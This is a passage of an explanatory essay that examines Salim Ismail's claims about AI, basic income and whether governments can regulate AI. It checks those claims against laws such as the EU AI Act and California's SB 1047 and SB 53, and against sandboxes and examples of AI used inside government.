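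He did not explain why a world with more jobs than anyone can imagine would need a basic income. Perhaps he wants it for the bad decade, when people have lost their jobs and the new companies don't yet exist. It also fits his longer-term hope that people will work because they want to. He said that societies which reach abundance end up with four activities, "food, art, music, and sex", and mentioned the Romans and the Mughals in India. In those societies, a ruling class enjoyed these pleasures by living off other people's labour. Robots could take over the labour, but somebody will own the robots, and a basic income is one way to share what they produce.

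*Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that a British minister, Jason Stockwood, had called for a basic income to cushion job losses from AI. Semafor lists Musk and Altman as supporters of similar schemes, and gives the main objections as the cost and trials that did not work as intended. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. Much of the government's revenue comes from taxes on wages. If Ismail is wrong about jobs, that revenue would shrink as more people came to need the payment, making it harder to fund.

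Ismail blames the public sector for the difficulty, but voters may not want a basic income either. TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (April 2026), published the same month as his interview, reported on a new global survey. Its headline suggests that a government offering a basic income in place of work would have trouble winning support.

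## Why does he doubt that governments can regulate AI, and what would he do instead?

KPMG invited senior executives to a summit in Toronto in May 2026 to hear how to get more value out of AI. Someone in the audience asked Ismail whether government policy could control AI, and he replied, "How freaked out do you want to be?" Digital Journal reported nothing more of his answer, and this reply gives no reason for doubting governments.

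Ismail had given his reason a month earlier, in an interview with Info-Tech Research Group. He argued that countries turn to autocrats because bringing every voter along takes too long, and "the world is changing so fast we don't have time". He wants to rebuild public institutions so that nobody has to choose between slow decisions and one leader's whim.

Many Americans share his doubts. In April 2026, Diamandis told the Moonshots panel that only 31% of Americans trust the government to regulate AI, according to Stanford's AI Index. Another panellist replied that about 33% trust the federal government at all, so the low figure may have little to do with AI.

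### An 18-month delay

Suppose a legislature takes 18 months, or 78 weeks, to pass a law. If AI doubles in power every ten weeks, the slower of Ismail's two rates, it will double 7.8 times in that period and become about 220 times as powerful. If it doubles every eight weeks, it will double 9.75 times and become about 860 times as powerful. A law written for AI as it was when drafting began would be useless by the time it passed.

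But Ismail never said what is doubling, and the result depends heavily on the rate. Gawdat estimates a doubling about every six months, which gives three doublings in the same period, an eightfold increase that lawmakers could plan for.

Real laws do take this long. A California senator introduced the state's first major bill on advanced AI in February 2024, but the state had no such law until September 2025. The European Commission proposed the EU's general AI law, the AI Act, in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. On speed alone, Ismail has a point about autocracies, since China had binding rules on generative AI in force by August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release.

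But his picture of democracy is too simple. Voters elect legislators rather than deciding on each measure, and legislators can leave the details to a regulator, which can change them without another vote. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, reviews interest rates eight times a year using authority delegated by Congress.

A president can also act quickly. *Trump Signs Mythos-Inspired Executive Order After Delay*, a podcast from the think tank CSIS, covers an order on AI innovation and security that Donald Trump issued on 2 June 2026. The *Moonshots* panel was already discussing Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, in April, so the government took about two months to respond, roughly the length of one of Ismail's doublings. But a country that relies on one man's orders is in the position Ismail warns about.

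### What he has said about particular laws

Ismail does not seem to have commented publicly on the EU AI Act or on either of California's two main AI safety bills. Carnegie Endowment's *The Future of AI Regulation* (2024) explains that the earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most advanced models to follow safety protocols and take "reasonable care" to avoid mass casualties and catastrophic cyberattacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Lawfare, a website on law and security. A year later he signed a milder successor, SB 53. *Why California's new AI safety law succeeded where SB 1047 failed* (Loconsolo, 2025) reports that SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and follow them.

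He also doesn't seem to have taken a position on federal pre-emption, which would stop American states from making their own AI laws. The Senate overwhelmingly rejected one such proposal in July 2025 (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025). That December, Trump signed an executive order to limit state regulation, which Hendrix (2025) discusses in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*.

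Ismail has had several chances to discuss these laws on Moonshots, but the episode listings don't record what he argued. The day after the 2024 election, he and Diamandis recorded an episode on how the new administration should handle disruptive technologies, with a segment titled "Rethinking Democracy in the AI Era". He was on the panel again in May 2026, for an episode whose listed topics include AI regulation, and in September, for one titled "Should we slow down AI progress?"

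The exception is data centres. In the April 2026 episode, Diamandis reported that Maine's legislature had passed an 18-month moratorium on new ones, the first statewide ban in the country, so that a task force could study their effects. He also reported that voters in Festus, a Missouri town of 12,000, had removed four council members who approved a $6 billion data centre. In an unlabelled reply, a speaker who was almost certainly Ismail urged listeners to be "evidentiary" and free-thinking, as Ismail had in his interview with Nielson.

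Ismail saw a "total lack of evidentiary thinking" in the opposition to data centres. He agreed with Dave Blundin, an investor on the panel, who had dismissed worries about water because data centres only recirculate it. That is wrong for the many data centres that evaporate water for cooling. More plausibly, Ismail said AI's real bottleneck might be "social license", meaning public consent, rather than chips or computing power. He then welcomed the opposition because it would push data centres into space sooner. But he thinks orbital data centres are five to seven years away, and an 18-month moratorium would end long before then.

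Festus and Maine are also evidence against the argument that democracies are too slow to regulate AI. A data centre takes years to build and can't be moved, so even a town council has power over it. Governments find it much harder to stop software at a border, but the most advanced models can't run without data centres.

### Free zones and sandboxes

Ismail gives governments the same advice he gives companies, which is to start change at the edge, where an institution's "immune system" can't attack the new idea. He credits the designer Buckminster Fuller with the idea that nobody can fix a system from inside. A government would relax the usual rules in a limited area and test a policy there. If the policy worked, Ismail says, "you just roll it out as fast as you can".

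His example is Dubai, where companies in economic free zones can try things in media or television without the normal restrictions. He also mentions sandbox experiments with stablecoins, digital tokens that people can exchange for ordinary money at a fixed rate. He accepts that this is harder for public bodies than for companies, because public bodies need audit trails and transparency and dislike risk.

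Dubai is a good example of the method working, but it worked slowly. Its first free zone, at Jebel Ali, opened in 1985 and let foreigners own a company outright. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) extended that right to most businesses elsewhere in the country in 2021, 36 years later.

A sandbox also needs an existing rule to relax. Argentina's deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, told a panel at Davos that he had no AI law to remove and wanted to keep it that way, according to Digital Watch's *Regulating at the Speed of Code* (2026). An AI company there would have little to gain from a sandbox. But Ismail's method is already part of the best-known AI law, the EU AI Act, which required every member state to set up at least one sandbox by August 2026. A company that follows its agreed testing plan in good faith is exempt from the Act's fines, but it still has to pay for any damage it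 causes to others, and the authorities can halt the test.

If AI improves as fast as Ismail says, that is a problem for sandboxes too. AI would become six to ten times as powerful during a six-month trial. By the time officials approved a system, its developer would have replaced it several times.

Trials are also bad at finding rare failures. If 1,000 people use a system without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the standard 95% upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*). At that rate, 100 million users would experience about 300,000 serious failures. Expanding in stages could let a government stop after the first few, rather than discover them all at once by rolling the system out as fast as it could.

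A sandbox only works, however, if the regulator can stop the trial. A regulator can close a stablecoin trial and make the company refund its customers, but nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once a developer has published them. A virus designed with AI's help would not stay inside a free zone. If nobody can contain AI, as either Ismail or Diamandis argued in 2024, a sandbox can't contain it either. Sandboxes suit products like a chatbot that helps people with their tax returns, where mistakes are small and officials can correct them. AI that could cause sudden or irreversible harm has to be tested in isolation before release, and somebody needs the authority to refuse permission.

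### AI inside government

Ismail is most hopeful about how governments could use AI themselves. He told Info-Tech Research Group that Colorado used to take about two years to approve a wind turbine, because officials had to check flight paths, water mains and power lines. One applicant, tired of waiting, put all this information on a Google map. Anyone could then choose a spot, and the system would approve or reject it in 30 seconds.

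He didn't name the applicant or the agency, or give a date, and there seems to be no public confirmation of the story. It is doubtful as he tells it, because developers must notify the Federal Aviation Administration before they build anything taller than 200 feet, which includes practically every commercial turbine. A state or county map therefore could not settle the flight-path question alone. A better-documented case is SolarAPP+, a tool from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado. It checks rooftop solar designs against the building code and lets local governments issue permits immediately.

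Both systems compare an application with fixed requirements, which ordinary software can do. For example, a computer can check in seconds whether a turbine is too close to a power line. But whether the neighbours should have to put up with the noise is a political question, and arguing about it may take up much of a two-year process.

His other example is inflation. He says the Federal Reserve is "completely guessing" when it tries to bring inflation down by a percentage point, because its data are a quarter or more out of date. He imagines an AI that monitors every financial transaction in the country in real time and suggests ten measures. A human would reject two as "a little bit off the wall" and adopt the other eight.

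The Fed's data are better than he suggests, since the government publishes inflation and employment figures every month. Its harder problem is predicting how people will react to a measure. Past transactions help less with that, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. The proposal would also let the state see every citizen's spending, which Ismail didn't discuss. The human check is weak too, because someone who can't follow the AI's reasoning can catch a wrong idea only if it looks odd. Ismail himself said that month that leaders barely understand the systems they have to govern.

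The UAE is trying a more cautious approach in a two-year project, which its minister Maryam bint Ahmed Al Hammadi described to Digital Watch's Davos panel. The government wants an AI model that analyses public comments on each law, checks whether court rulings agree with the law and identifies requirements that are too burdensome. The model can point out violations but can't impose penalties.

Before this project began, the UAE had updated 90% of its laws in four years by having hundreds of teams work simultaneously on its leaders' orders. Those leaders are hereditary rulers who don't have to win elections, so this is the autocratic speed that Ismail describes. But Argentina, a democracy, has abolished 13,500 regulations. Sturzenegger said his team could move quickly because it had spent the two years before President Javier Milei took office sorting the country's laws into those to keep,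 change or scrap. Legislators could similarly prepare for AI by drafting emergency powers before they need them.

Ismail hopes for much larger savings. He says the Republican Party once invited him to address its leaders, and that he proposed a talk on cutting the cost of government tenfold within ten years. The talk fell through when he explained that this meant embracing technology and his contact replied that Republicans couldn't do that. If he meant total federal spending, now about $7 trillion a year, a tenfold cut would leave $700 billion. The universal basic income he also supports would cost more than four times that, even at $1,000 a month.

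### Small democracies and city states

When the conversation returned to voters, Ismail told Nielson that the solution is "to go to small democracies." He cited the pandemic, in which he said all the smaller countries did very well and all the big ones failed miserably. New Zealand and Singapore fit his claim, but Peru and Bulgaria reported some of the highest death rates in the world, and Japan, with about 125 million people, had one of the lowest among rich countries.

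He expects city states to replace nation states. He asked why Montreal would need Quebec or Canada if it had solar power, vertical farms and satellite internet. A small government can probably consult its citizens and change course faster than a large one. It could sensibly decide how its own schools, police and taxis use AI.

A free Montreal would have much less influence than California over the companies that build the models. At its event on SB 1047, the Carnegie Endowment presented the California bill as one that could shape policy nationally and internationally. California has that influence because many leading AI companies are there and its market is huge, with about 39 million people, more than most countries have. A free Montreal could ban a dangerous model and still suffer if someone elsewhere used it to build a weapon. Replacing about 200 countries with thousands of city states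 would also make a worldwide agreement much harder to reach.

Small jurisdictions are useful as experiments. Blundin told the *Moonshots* panel that New Hampshire had considered a one-year moratorium on data centres and instead passed a law giving people and businesses a right to use AI. Maine's legislature chose the opposite, and other states can watch what happens in both. Federal pre-emption could end these comparisons, so Ismail has good reason, on his own principles, to oppose it.

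These proposals are mainly about making government work better. The question in Toronto was whether government could control AI, and neither faster turbine permits nor an independent Montreal would give anyone the power to inspect a dangerous model or stop its release.

### Laws that allow for change

The usual alternative to a slow, detailed law is one that somebody can update. Laura Gilbert, who used to run the British government's AI incubator, told a Fortune conference that she worried about over-specific regulation because "it's going to take years to rewrite it". Others reject the premise that AI moves too fast to regulate. AIhub's *The Good Robot podcast* (2024) says Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a policy think tank, argue that this idea is "fake news".

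The history of the EU AI Act offers some support to both sides. Companies that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring were due to face its main requirements in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, which is the kind of failure Ismail predicts. Some of Europe's largest companies have the opposite complaint, that the rollout is too fast and too rigid, according to GZERO Media's *Europe's AI Act*. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, insists there that the Act's designers meant it to evolve.

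The Act's text supports him. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new statute. The Commission can also add to the list of high-risk uses. These powers don't guarantee that officials will use them in time, but they remove most of the delay that Ismail blames on voters.

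Liability needs even less updating. SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard would have required more of developers as they learned more about the dangers, with no amendment. Existing law already imposes some liability. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the common law doesn't excuse a company because a computer caused the harm. But courts usually act after the damage is done, and a company that causes a catastrophe may not have enough money to pay for it, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should.

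Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released a draft federal framework for AI, which CSIS discusses in the same episode as Trump's June order. Any federal law would face the problem of delay, but how much that matters depends on what the law does.

Suppose Congress passed a law that put government evaluators inside AI companies, but only after 18 months. If Ismail is right about how fast AI improves, it would be 220 to 860 times as powerful by then. The public would go without that protection in the meantime, which could do great harm. But the delay would not make the evaluators' job obsolete, because they would examine whatever models the companies had when they arrived.
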